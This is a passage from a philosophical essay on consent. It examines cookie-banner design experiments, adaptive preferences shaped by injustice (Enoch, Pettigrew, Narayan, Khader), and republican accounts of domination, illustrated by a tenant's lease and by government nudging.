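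Colour and order had little effect compared with hiding a button, which matters when interpreting audits. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an audit that found visual nudging on 86% of the leading German sites that offered a reject button. Highlighting a button probably changes fewer answers than hiding one, but hiding is common too. Farronato and colleagues, citing a 2019 study, report that 78.5% of cookie banners deliberately obstruct a choice.

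Rejecting cookies seems to have become easier. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) tested an automated tool on 351 sites with banners. The tool could reject cookies directly on 224 of them and through the settings on another 39. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) followed 2,400 sites for nine months. After regulators took enforcement action, the share with a visible "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points.

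### How many would not have agreed?

These experiments make it possible to estimate how much of the agreement depends on the layout. Let *a* be the share of people who agree under one layout and *b* the smaller share who agree under another. If chance decided who saw which, then among those who agreed under the first layout, the share who would not have agreed under the second is at least

(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

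On the selected sites, about 73 in 100 people accepted when the reject button was hidden, and 65 in 100 when it was visible. So at least 8 of the 73, or 11%, accepted only because of the layout. The true figure is higher if some people accept only when rejecting is easy, but there can't be many of them.

| Layouts compared | Agree under the first | Agree under the second | Would not have agreed under the second |
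|---|---|---|---|
| Reject hidden, then all visible (selected sites) | 73% | 65% | At least 11% |
| Reject hidden, then all visible (ordinary browsing) | 66% | 61% | At least 8% |
| Reject hidden, then accept hidden (selected sites) | 73% | 19% | At least 75% |
| Boxes ticked, then unticked | 83.55% | 0.16% | At least 99.8% |

The last row uses figures from an experiment by Utz and colleagues, as reported by Nouwens and colleagues. Nouwens and colleagues' own experiment suggests why pre-ticked boxes make such a difference. Their participants submitted the detailed settings 124 times and changed nothing on 103 of those occasions.

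People who would not have agreed to cookies under a different design would not necessarily have refused them. When the accept button was hidden, about 43% of users on the selected sites rejected all cookies and 31% closed the banner. Closing the banner usually leaves tracking on in the United States, but 52% of participants believed it meant rejecting cookies. When Farronato and colleagues counted each closed banner according to what the user thought closing it meant, they estimated that about 63% of people intended to accept and 30% to reject.

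This is good evidence for defenders of banners, because most people who click "accept" on a banner with a hidden reject button would also accept on a fair one. But the company can't tell which users are the one in nine who would not, and it could find out what all of them want by moving the reject button into view.

### The cost of one more click

Moving a reject button into a banner's settings keeps every option open, which was the landlord's other defence, but the small extra effort has a large effect on what people choose. Users spent an average of 7.34 seconds on the plain banner during ordinary browsing, and going into the settings added about four seconds. On the selected sites, moving the reject button there cut the rejection rate from 24% to about 6%.

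By the usual standards, an option that takes four seconds to reach is still open. Thaler and Sunstein require only that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid. Parmer cites a similar condition from Yashar Saghai, that a person can easily resist the influence. Schmidt and Engelen distinguish the options someone has from what she does with them. By Colburn's test of voluntariness, a person who accepts because she can't be bothered to open a menu has accepted voluntarily, since an extra click does nobody serious harm.

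The extra click can still be objectionable, because some people don't know what is behind it. Participants in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment complained that the banners "forced them to accept", when they could have rejected on the second screen. For these people, the company had hidden the option to reject, not just made it slightly slower to reach.

Small delays also add up. The average participant in the larger experiment visited 53 different sites in a week. If every site showed a banner, the time spent on banners would be worth about $4 a week at the average American wage, and anyone who always opened the settings would lose another three minutes or so. No single website causes much of this delay. Farronato and colleagues estimated that letting people choose once, in their browser, would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best possible site-by-site banner. In their May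 2026 summary of the study, they made the more modest claim that browser controls would bring an improvement 150% larger than banning manipulative designs would.

The effort isn't the same for everybody either. In *The Privacy Placebo*, Guo and Wei (2026) measured how much a visitor has to do to reach any alternative to accepting. Their score adds up the screens she scrolls through, the seconds she waits, the times the keyboard cursor loops and the panels she has to open. The median was 2.1 on a desktop computer with a mouse and 3.5 on a phone-sized screen with keyboard controls, which some disabled people depend on. They classed only 84 of the 500 sites they examined as showing an alternative immediately, although they did not design the sample to represent the whole web.

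Enoch's idea of contrastive consent helps explain what is wrong with the hidden button. The user agreed to tracking rather than a search through the settings, but not rather than a simple refusal, because the banner never showed her those two options side by side. Whether the company may rely on her click depends on whether it owed her that comparison. It is reasonable to think it did, because the search serves only to discourage her and the company is the one asking for permission. The effort of moving house is different because the tenant's landlord didn't create it to get her signature.

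### A reversal test

To judge whether an arrangement produced someone's consent, one can ask whether she would still have agreed if the option-setter had made three changes:

1. **Reverse the default.** If doing nothing counts as agreement, suppose that it counts as refusal.
2. **Equalise the effort.** Put acceptance and refusal on the same screen, the same number of steps away.
3. **Disclose the arrangement.** Tell her who chose the layout, what it is likely to make her do and what they gain if she does it.

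If someone would still agree if the options were laid out differently, she has no complaint about the layout, however cynical the designer was. If she would not, her agreement is poor evidence of what she wants, and a party that arranged the options to get it shouldn't treat it as permission.

The second change calls for accepting and refusing to take equal effort, because making acceptance harder would be too strict. Only 19% of users accepted when the accept button was the hidden one, but many of the others probably had a mild preference for accepting that wasn't worth four seconds to them. Mild preferences should count too, and a fair banner would have recorded them.

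The first change shows why a good default is not the same as consent. Farronato and colleagues calculated that the best site-by-site banner for users' welfare would show all the options and treat closing it as acceptance, because most people want to accept. Even if they are right about welfare, about half of their participants thought that closing a banner meant refusing, so this rule would often record a "yes" from someone who meant "no". Automatic enrolment also fails the first part of the test, since many employees would not have joined the plan unprompted. This matters less because the savings belong to the employee, and the employer has reasons for the policy other than her failure to object.

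*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them, but that they depend on whether the person already wanted the option. Designers therefore lose little by disclosing a nudge. For the same reason, a notice saying "we put this button first because we earn more when you click it" would not by itself make a lopsided banner fair. Asking people about their choice afterwards may reveal more. In one experiment, people who saw a banner with a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than others did, remembered their choice less accurately and, once reminded of it, regretted it more often.

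The test is limited in practice because experiments can show what share of people would have chosen differently, but not which people. The tenant herself may not know whether she would have signed the two-year lease if the landlord had listed all the leases on one page. A website with millions of visitors has less excuse for not knowing how its layout affects choices, since it can show different layouts to different visitors and compare what they choose.

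More fundamentally, some people have no settled preference for the test to recover. Nouwens and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that their answers matched their ideal privacy settings. Of the 25 who didn't choose "agree" or "strongly agree", 11 somewhat agreed and 11 disagreed to some degree, and some said they didn't know what their ideal settings were. In the larger experiment, 31% of participants varied their choices between websites when the layout stayed neutral, and 69% did so when it changed. Some of the 31% had good reasons, such as trusting one site more than another, but others may have been making up their minds on the spot.

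If a person would accept under one fair layout and refuse under another, she had no settled preference, so neither layout tricked her out of one. But the company can't use her agreement to justify the layout that produced it. It has to defend the layout in some other way, for instance by showing that a mistaken "yes" would do her little harm and be easy to take back.

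## When the options have shaped what people want

Suppose the tenant passes the reversal test. The landlord prints the leases side by side with no box ticked and admits that long leases suit him, and she still signs for two years because she likes the idea of a long lease. Suppose also that she has only ever lived in a town where landlords offered only long leases. She would like them just as much however fairly he designed the form, so a better form can't show whether she likes them only because nobody offered her a short one.

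Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if a person formed or changed it in response to what was available. Steven Lukes claimed that power works on desires themselves, and adaptive preferences are one way it could do so. If consent matters because it lets people run their own lives, it is unclear how much consent is worth when other people's restrictions have produced the wants behind it.

### Sour grapes

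Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they must be sour and stops wanting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that Elster thought of this as a "blind psychic process", which happens without the fox's awareness and spares him the discomfort of wanting what he can't have. Elster called deliberate adaptation *character planning*. For example, a runner with a ruined knee might set out to become fond of swimming. Elster thought that this was easier to reconcile with autonomy.

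Ben Colburn, who also amended Olsaretti's test of voluntariness, tried to explain what is wrong with the unconscious kind. He calls an influence *covert* if the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference. The fox can't think "I only believe the grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and still believe they are sour. For Colburn, covert influence undermines autonomy because the person has not really chosen the preference for herself. His objection doesn't apply to the runner, because her plan works even when she is aware of it.

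Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed by covert influences. Colburn discusses someone who learns what really caused her to like ice cream and still likes it. Bruckner suspects him of confusing the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it. An advertisement may have given her the taste, but her reason for eating ice cream today is that it's delicious. Focusing on covert influences also seems to miss some of the most worrying cases, such as a woman who knows exactly how her upbringing taught her to put herself last and is proud of it.

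### What counts as adapting

Enoch's 2020 article is the fullest recent treatment of adaptive preferences and consent. He complains that the usual examples don't make clear which option the person now ranks below the new one. A teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers she has no great talent for music and chooses philosophy. If she only prefers philosophy to law, she hasn't adapted, because she always ranked them that way. She has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to music, so that she would turn down a career as a great composer if it became possible.

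The risks and losses attached to an option also complicate matters. A fox who gives up because the climb looks dangerous can still think the grapes are sweet. Similarly, a woman who stays in a community because she would lose her family by leaving can still think well of life outside it.

By this standard, the tenant who signs a two-year lease because the other leases are worse does not have an adaptive preference. She would have one only if the lack of a cheap one-year lease had led her to prefer the two-year lease to a cheap one-year lease.

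Enoch finds something irrational in adapting what we want to what we can get. Suppose somebody offers you a fortune for believing that the number of stars is even. The money is a reason to have the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. In the same way, the misery of longing for grapes you can't reach is a reason to stop wanting them, but it doesn't make them less sweet. He allows that this may be a good reason all things considered, and that adapting may help people living under oppression survive. He doesn't think the irrationality makes a preference any less a person's own, so if some adaptive preferences are not fully a person's own, there must be another explanation.

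### Harmony, content and history

Enoch's main example is a young woman in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry, or even starve themselves, so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She chooses to do the same, and would rather her husband have too much than have enough herself. Most people feel that this preference is not entirely hers.

She has not lost sovereignty, since she still has the last word on what she eats. But a person can have sovereignty without nonalienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments, or nonalienation without sovereignty. Hiding a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes may bring his life closer to his own commitments while depriving him of the last word. Enoch thinks the hungry woman lacks nonalienation, and he considers three ways of explaining why.

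One explanation, which goes back to Harry Frankfurt, is that people are not fully autonomous when they act on desires they wish they didn't have. An addict who takes a drug but would rather not want it is an example. This is plausible for the addict, but the woman may endorse her preference wholeheartedly, with no wish to be rid of it. By Frankfurt's standard, the more completely her society has shaped her, the more autonomous she is. Enoch thinks this refutes every account that depends only on the person's own psychology.

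The preference is bad for her and unfair, but that doesn't seem to be why it isn't really hers. A different woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love, in a place where nobody expects it of women. Her choice may be unwise, but it seems to be her own. And if someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences than she had before, those preferences would still not be fully hers, even though there would be nothing wrong with their content.

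The remaining approach is to examine how the preference was formed. All preferences have causes outside the person, so an account of this kind has to say which causes make a preference less her own. Many philosophers have tried to do so without moral judgments, for instance by listing coercion and manipulation, or by asking whether the person would endorse the process if she reflected on it. Enoch objects that a deeply oppressed woman might well endorse it, and that it isn't clear that anyone has coerced or manipulated her. He also doubts that anyone can define coercion without moral judgments, and the long argument over baselines supports his doubt. Even a good list wouldn't explain why these causes, and not others, make a preference less one's own.

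### Injustice in the history of a preference

His own proposal is both historical and moral. A preference is not fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's own rights have shaped it in the appropriate way. The woman learned to want less food in a society that routinely wrongs women. When she acts on that preference, she is closer to serving other people's purposes than to directing her own life.

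The fox, however, lost his taste for the grapes because they grew too high, which is nobody's fault. Enoch then changes the fable so that the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily reach them, but Aesop takes them away for the sake of the story. The fox comes to prefer not having them, and this time the preference does suffer from what Natalie Stoljar calls an "autonomy deficit".

The words "in the appropriate way" matter because injustice can also cause an autonomous preference. Suppose kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing and keeps playing after his release. Without the kidnapping he might never have touched a piano, but his love of playing seems to be entirely his own. Enoch argues that the injustice of the confinement is incidental to how the man came to love playing, whereas the process that shapes a nonautonomous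 preference has to be sensitive to the injustice of the conditions. He admits that this doesn't settle exactly which causal links count.

The requirement is harder to apply than it looks. A man snowed in with a piano might also have learned to love it, which fits the idea that the kidnapping's injustice was incidental. But the fox would also have stopped wanting the grapes if they had grown out of reach, so Aesop's injustice looks incidental too. Asking what the injustice took away may separate the two cases better. Aesop deprived the fox of the grapes he then stopped wanting, and the woman's society deprives her of the food she has learned not to want. The kidnappers, however, took the man's freedom, which he never stopped wanting.

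On Enoch's account, the deficit in autonomy is larger when the injustice is more serious and when it played a bigger part than other causes in producing the preference. If something else would have been enough to produce the preference anyway, the preference may still be autonomous. Someone who settles for very little because of a hardship that wronged nobody, and who wishes he wanted more, also lacks full autonomy, but for the reason Frankfurt gave.

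People can also make such a preference their own. The hungry woman might come to understand how her society taught her to eat less, see what was wrong with that, and still decide to keep putting her family first. Enoch thinks this could remove the deficit, provided that the motives behind her decision have no such deficit themselves. That condition is hard to meet, since the upbringing that gave her the preference probably also affected how she judges it. But without some way to make such preferences their own, people born into an unjust society could never become autonomous.

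One worry is that a strict enough theory of justice would leave hardly anyone with autonomous preferences. Enoch accepts that many of our preferences may be less than fully autonomous, but says this is a worry about politics, not about his theory. His answer is reasonable because he thinks deficits in autonomy vary in size, so a small one need not void consent. A woman whose preferences were shaped slightly by unfair treatment at school can still give consent that counts nearly as much as anyone's.

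### Pettigrew's counterexamples

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) agrees that content can't be the whole problem, but argues that oppression sometimes produces autonomous preferences. In one example, a gay man in a violently homophobic society prizes his self-sufficiency, but he sees that he can't end the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now rather defeat homophobia with them even if he could do it alone. He formed this preference because of oppression, and because the option he once preferred was closed to him, yet Pettigrew is reluctant to call it nonautonomous.

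In his other example, a society believes that boys are innately wise and should grow up without criticism or restraint, but it corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The men turn out badly and the women turn out well. The girls' upbringing reflects an insulting view of them, but it would be strange to conclude that their decency isn't their own.

Both examples refute the claim that any preference with oppression in its history has a deficit. They count less against the narrower claim that a deficit arises when people stop wanting what an injustice has taken from them. The activist's society owes him safety and respect, and he has never stopped wanting them. Nobody wronged the girls by teaching them not to be cruel. Enoch doesn't state his view this way, but he could. He could also say that the activist has since made his preference his own.

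Pettigrew also objects that the account may be circular. In an imagined society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, while the roles open to men reward ambition. Each sex comes to want the roles open to it, without going to extremes, and then gets them. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether it has distorted people's preferences, but on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are distorted depends on whether the society is oppressive.

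Enoch foresaw this danger and ruled out any appeal to an injustice that consists only in the damage to autonomy it is meant to explain. That answers the objection when there is an independent wrong. For example, a society that bars women from the professions violates their rights whatever they have come to want. But the objection still holds when nobody bars anyone from anything, everyone is content, and the only possible complaint is about how they came to be content. Pettigrew thinks there may then be no fact about whether the society is oppressive, and Enoch's account cannot show that there is.

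### The room left for agency

Pettigrew offers a positive account of his own in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, which the American Philosophical Association publishes. He starts with two people whose consent seems defective even though it rests on genuine preferences:

- A host gives a guest an ornament that the guest has admired. The host always wants others to have what they want, because his family punished him as a child whenever he sought anything for his own enjoyment.
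- A seriously ill patient asks for an operation that might cure her or kill her. Without it she won't be able to work, and her schools, her parents and every film she has seen have taught her that an unproductive life is worthless.

Pettigrew thinks that the guest does wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if the host had never offered it, and that the surgeon who operates doesn't act well either. He contrasts these cases with that of Holt, who never wanted children. Holt's society punishes childless people with stigma and material penalties, Holt's partner adds more pressure, and Holt gives in and has a child. Through looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull and repetitive as a way of forming a bond, and correcting the child as a way of helping someone find out who they are. Pettigrew says that if Holt later agrees to have another child, that consent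 is fully effective.

Holt is a harder case for Enoch than the activist is. Society owed Holt the freedom to remain childless without penalty, but Holt no longer wants to remain childless. Pettigrew explains that what matters is exactly how unjust pressure forms a preference. Holt's new preference comes from paying close attention to parenthood itself. The host, by contrast, adopted his preferences to protect himself, since someone who really wants nothing for himself never slips up and gets punished. That left him little room to decide what to want. The patient had room to decide, but her society had withheld what she needed to do it well, such as other ways of thinking about a life without work.

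This is an improvement because it explains why two people under similar pressure can differ in how far their preferences are their own. It also fits the pianist's case, since she spent years attending to the piano. In principle, the same question about how preferences form applies to a feed that changes its users' tastes.

But it can be hard to tell Holt from the fox. A parent who can't give a child back has a strong motive to find the games delightful, and from the outside, learning to see what is good about parenthood looks much like talking oneself into it. Pettigrew would presumably say that Holt has noticed something real. If so, whether a preference can support consent again depends partly on its content, because its object has to be worth wanting. His proposal also still relies on the idea of injustice, since he asks which preferences formed under *unjust* social pressure can ground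 consent. He leaves open why the pressure has to be unjust, or social, for the problem to arise.

### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Dale Dorsey argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to adaptation. He takes no stand on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Enoch's own argument gives this some support. The fox's preference is adaptive but lacks the kind of deficit that injustice produces. A preference that someone instils by unjust means can have a deficit even if it has nothing to do with which options were available. The injustice makes the difference in both cases. So finding that a preference is adaptive is a reason to look into its history, but doesn't settle anything about the person's consent.

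Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This is surely right about ordinary life. People who adjust to a modest talent, a small town or a bad knee are often wiser than those who don't, and if every such adjustment made consent suspect, few adults could validly consent to anything.

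Bruckner relies on the person's own reflection to separate good adaptations from bad ones. The hungry woman would easily pass that test as it stands. In his later reply to Colburn, however, he says the person should reflect on how the preference was formed as well as what it is for. That is much more demanding, and it comes close to the eyes-open endorsement that Enoch thinks can make a preference one's own. They still disagree about the woman who examines everything and sees no injustice in it, because Enoch would say that her satisfaction may show only how deep the oppression goes.

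### Prisoners, dupes and bargains

The most serious objection to all this is about who gets to judge whom. *Minds of Their Own* (Narayan 2002) describes two imaginary figures who recur in Western discussions of women elsewhere. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows her community's customs only because others force her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" does so because she believes in them completely. Narayan responds with the actual opinions of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public.

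The veiled women Narayan describes complain that the veil makes them faint in hot weather, trip into drains and look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". They also say that the veil is part of who they are, gives them standing in the community, and lets a woman slip off to the cinema while her husband thinks she is at the bazaar. Narayan says that these women, who are neither prisoners nor dupes, are choosing a bundle of things, only some of which they want, without the power to separate them. She calls this bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase from the title of Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988).

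Khader's essay *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives a similar example. A teenage girl leaves school to marry the man her parents proposed. There are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, and marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that she would lose too much by refusing the match. An outsider who decides that she isn't autonomous has little reason to ask why she is leaving, and may never learn that the real problem is poverty, or violence at the school.

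Neither example is a counterexample to Enoch, who insists that choosing the best of a bad set of options is not adapting and may even express autonomy. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) also argues mainly against a different theory, on which people can't be autonomous at all unless their social conditions are good enough. Enoch looks at the history of particular preferences and doesn't define autonomy.

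But two of Khader's points do apply to Enoch. She says it is hard in practice to tell whether a person has absorbed an oppressive norm or is only complying with it, particularly when the observer comes from another culture and already assumes that tradition and reflection are incompatible. Enoch agrees that this calls for modesty. Khader also compares a girl who has learned that women shouldn't earn an income with a boy who has learned that he should earn one because he is a boy. Both have absorbed what their society taught, and she finds it strange to call only the girl's beliefs nonautonomous. Enoch's account does seem to treat them differently, because the society wrongs her and not him. He would say that the fault lies in her situation, not in her. Khader answers that calling someone nonautonomous has consequences whatever the speaker intends, because people use the concept of autonomy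 to decide whose judgment deserves respect.

She gives several reasons to expect those consequences to be bad. Restricting beauty treatments might free some women from a sexist norm but deprive disabled women of a way to resist being treated as sexless. Some of the women Narayan describes depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity, so closing the shrine to liberate them would hurt them. Reformers who override women's objections also lose their best evidence of what is wrong with a reform.

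Narayan therefore wants a very minimal standard of autonomy wherever the state might use force. By this standard, a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced her, even if it was her only palatable option. Narayan asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them to scrub it off, supposedly for their own liberation. The example makes a strong case for her standard as a limit on the police, but the standard is much weaker as a measure of what consent shows, since it would give us no reason to question the hungry woman's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism, that such minimal standards overlook the complex effects of oppressive norms on people.

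### What a deficit changes

Separating these two jobs resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the music lover, now happily a philosopher, tells a friend he can have her instruments. If she adapted to a real lack of talent, he may take them, and anyone who stopped him would be interfering with her choice as well as his. But if someone had lied to her about her prospects as a musician, Enoch thinks her permission may not have its full force, even if the friend had no part in the lie, though he may not be to blame if he doesn't know about it.

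One reason for leaving people alone is weaker when injustice has shaped what they want. We often help a friend with a project we think is a mistake, because it is his life. Enoch argues that we have less reason to help if the friend wants the project only because of injustices done to him. By the same reasoning, the usual objection that interference stops people from living by their own commitments has less force when injustice gave them those commitments.

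But interference still needs a reason, even when an objection to it has been removed. Anyone who wants to override the hungry woman has to show that doing so would make her life better. Such interventions are often costly and only partly successful, and outsiders can easily mistake a bargain for an adaptation. She also still has a claim to make the final decision. John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed suppressing it, because the women had entered it voluntarily. Enoch criticises him for treating their consent as decisive without asking how their society had formed their wishes. But Enoch doesn't conclude that Mill was wrong to oppose suppression, and he leaves it to later work to decide how much weight sovereignty should have when nonalienation is missing.

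A husband who gains from the way his community divides its food is in a different position from someone who wants to abolish that arrangement. He can't defend it by pointing out that his wife prefers it, because the community has to answer for her preference too. A government that wants to help her can start by changing the conditions that produce such preferences. Narayan favours giving women better access to education and jobs, which widens their options without forbidding anything.

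The tenant's liking for long leases is a much milder case. If short leases are rare in her town because few people want them, nobody has wronged her, and her preference is as much her own as the philosopher's is. If the landlords illegally agreed with each other not to offer short leases, they could hardly defend themselves by saying that she likes long ones. Even then, the council would not help her by cancelling a lease she is happy with. It could instead make the landlords offer one-year leases at a fair rent, so that she could find out whether she still prefers two years.

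## When one party can change the options later

Suppose nothing was wrong with how the tenant came to sign her two-year lease at £1,150. The landlord withheld no option she was entitled to, he laid out the form fairly, and her preference for long leases is her own. But one clause lets him change any term, including the rent, with thirty days' notice, while she owes rent for the full two years. He is kind and has never used the clause, but she still hesitates to complain when her boiler breaks.

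Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, hold that the clause makes her less free even if he never uses it. They call his power to interfere in her choices domination, because she doesn't control it. The clause also makes it unclear what she has consented to, since he can rewrite the terms she agreed to.

### Three ideas of freedom

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what it takes to be free in a choice:

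- Non-frustration, which he finds in Thomas Hobbes: nothing stops the person from taking the option she prefers.
- Non-interference, Isaiah Berlin's account: nobody has closed off any of the options, including those she doesn't want. Berlin compared options to doors, all of which must be open.
- Non-domination, Pettit's own account: every door is open, and nobody else can close one at will.

The accounts differ on whether the tenant is free to decide about keeping a cat.

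| | The lease bans cats, but she doesn't want one | The lease allows cats, and the landlord can't change that | The lease allows cats, but the landlord can ban them at will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-frustration | Free | Free | Free |
| Non-interference | Unfree | Free | Free |
| Non-domination | Unfree | Free | Unfree |

Pettit has an argument against each of the accounts he rejects, and he set out the pair in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). The argument against non-frustration comes from Berlin:

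1. If a person is free whenever her preferred option is open, a prisoner can become free by learning to prefer his cell.
2. A prisoner can't become free just by changing what he wants.
3. So a person can have her preferred option open and still be unfree.

The natural remedy is to require that every option be open. Pettit then argues in the same way against non-interference:

1. If a person is free whenever nobody closes any of her options, a prisoner can become free by charming the jailer into leaving the doors unlocked.
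2. A prisoner can't become free just by winning the jailer's favour, because what he can do still depends on the jailer's will.
3. So a person can have every option open and still be unfree.

The argument about the prisoner's wants is hard to reject. The one about the jailer's favour is weaker because its second premise is plausible only while the jailer can still lock the prisoner up again. A prisoner who charms his way out and settles abroad is surely free. A defender of non-interference can also reply that the prisoner never had the option of leaving without charming the jailer. Pettit's best case is therefore a master who is kind without being flattered. The Romans thought that even this master's slave was unfree, and Pettit says the same of an employee whose indulgent boss may fire her at will.

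Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, depending, for example, on how lasting the power is, what the other party would lose by using it, and whether that party could remove an option or only make it more burdensome. As a rough test, he suggests that people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, whereas the tenant has reason to defer to the landlord whenever the boiler breaks.

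### What the tenant agreed to

The tenant's signature might cover only the terms on the day she signed. The landlord would then need fresh consent for every change, and the clause letting him change the terms would have no effect. That seems unfair to him, since she read the clause before signing. Or her signature might cover whatever he later decides, in which case she has already agreed to pay £3,000 a month. But she can't have understood what she was authorising if nobody had yet thought of it. In Enoch's terms, she agreed to this lease rather than the others on offer, and a rent of £3,000 was not part of that comparison.

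The most reasonable reading is that she agreed to the kinds of change both of them expected, such as a rise in line with inflation or new rules about the bins. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, gives an example of agreeing to this kind of limited discretion. A diner who orders *omakase* at a sushi restaurant lets the chef choose the meal. The diner expects to enjoy it, both understand that some dishes, such as a burrito, would be outside the limits, and the diner can eat elsewhere if the meal disappoints him. Taylor concludes that the chef has no arbitrary power over him.

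When a power lasts, as it does under a lease, it also matters whether the person who consented to it can take it back. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) uses Pettit's example of someone who wants to eat less sugar and gives his partner the key to his sweet cupboard, on condition that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes with what he eats but doesn't dominate him, because he can get the key back. If he had handed it over for good, he would have consented just as fully but lost all control. Schmidt concludes that consenting to a power is different from controlling it.

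The example still holds despite the 24-hour delay, because the delay serves the man's own purpose of not eating sweets at midnight. Ulysses went further when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens. He couldn't revoke his consent at the time, but the sailors were following his instructions and the danger would soon be over. The tenant's notice period, by contrast, favors her landlord, who can change the terms in thirty days when she may need two years to escape them.

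Even if the landlord lets the tenant leave early, the cost of moving gives him power over her, because, as with the town budgets, a worse fallback lets the other side ask for more. Suppose moving would cost her £1,800, similar flats are available at £1,150 a month, and she wants to stay another 18 months. Spread over that time, the cost of moving is £100 a month, so he can charge her nearly £1,250 before leaving would save her money. If moving costs £5,400, he can charge nearly £1,450.

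Philosophers disagree about whether someone can validly consent to domination itself. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, while Nozick believed a free system would allow it. Pettit holds that a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it, so agreeing to a master doesn't make her less subject to one. Her consent may still permit some of what the master does. For example, a worker who takes a job with no security because it pays well has validly agreed to follow ordinary instructions.

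That permission has two limits. It covers only the kinds of instruction she could foresee, and it weakens as it becomes harder to withdraw, because the employer is then relying on what she wanted years ago and the final decision is no longer hers. A contract of slavery exceeds both limits. The tenant's clause comes close to doing so if the landlord reads it as broadly as its wording allows.

### Public control of a power to nudge

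Critics of nudging argue that it lets governments dominate their citizens, because people can control a power only if they can see it at work, and nudges are hard to see. Schmidt calls a power that people can't control *alien control*. He replies that governments can make nudges visible enough and put them under democratic control.

Schmidt counts a nudge as visible enough if a watchful person could, with reasonable effort, spot it and understand its purpose, both before and after it comes into force. Requiring everyone to notice every nudge would be too strict. A government that announced it would use subliminal advertising would still fail the standard, because nobody could detect a particular advertisement when it appeared. By the same standard, a changed default is easier to follow than the regulations behind a new car or the farm subsidies that affect the price of a European cabbage.

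Citizens also need some way to act on what they see. Schmidt adopts Pettit's view that citizens control the state if they share equally in influencing what it does and can push it in a direction they choose. Besides voting, this requires courts and regulators that check the government, and campaign groups that examine and contest its decisions. Citizens don't have to intervene all the time, just as a rider can let a horse go where it likes and still be in control, provided the reins work.

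This is a good answer to the claim that nudging is bound to dominate people, though it doesn't vindicate any actual government. It is more convincing for the public as a whole than for someone in a permanent minority, whose equal share of influence may never change anything. Courts and campaign groups matter more to such a person than elections do.

### Could a private firm meet these conditions?

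Schmidt thinks that private companies typically meet neither condition. They rarely publish their marketing strategies in full or explain why they chose them, and they answer to shareholders more than to customers. He concludes that people who worry about domination should usually want more public nudging, because governments can use it to contain private nudging. A government might replace a company's design with its own, as with plain cigarette packets, or require stricter default privacy settings. It might also add a counter-nudge, such as traffic-light labels on food.

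A firm could be transparent by publishing every change to its terms, with the reasons and the measured effects. Giving customers control is harder. A housing co-operative whose tenants elect the board and can dismiss it would come close. The landlord might promise to consult a panel of tenants before using his clause, but if he can dissolve the panel whenever he likes, they depend on his goodwill as the prisoner depends on the jailer's.

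Most firms can therefore meet the condition only if somebody outside can hold them to it. Schmidt points out that a regulator need not intervene constantly to do this, because the threat of regulation may be enough to make a company drop a harmful practice. But a state with enough power to restrain every landlord can also dominate their tenants. Pettit calls the question of who will guard people against their guardian "age-old", and the traditional republican answer is a mixed constitution, in which no single person or body rules.

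### Does only the probability of interference matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that an unused power makes anyone unfree. Moen attributes to them, among others, the "pure negative" view of freedom, on which a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it. Carter and Kramer still think that people under another's power usually have less freedom. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes Carter's explanation that such people are more likely, as an empirical matter, to face constraints.

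This view also takes into account interference that would happen only if a person behaved differently. As Carter and Shnayderman point out, liberals have always counted many interferences that are possible but not actual. Suppose the landlord would ban cats if the tenant complained about the boiler. She can keep her cat or complain, but not both, so she has already lost an option even though he has done nothing. A slave who must grovel to be left alone is unfree for the same reason.

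The two sides therefore agree about most real cases. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, acknowledges that his earlier criticism of republicans left unclear why they agree. Domination and a loss of negative freedom might be the same thing, or different things that usually occur together.

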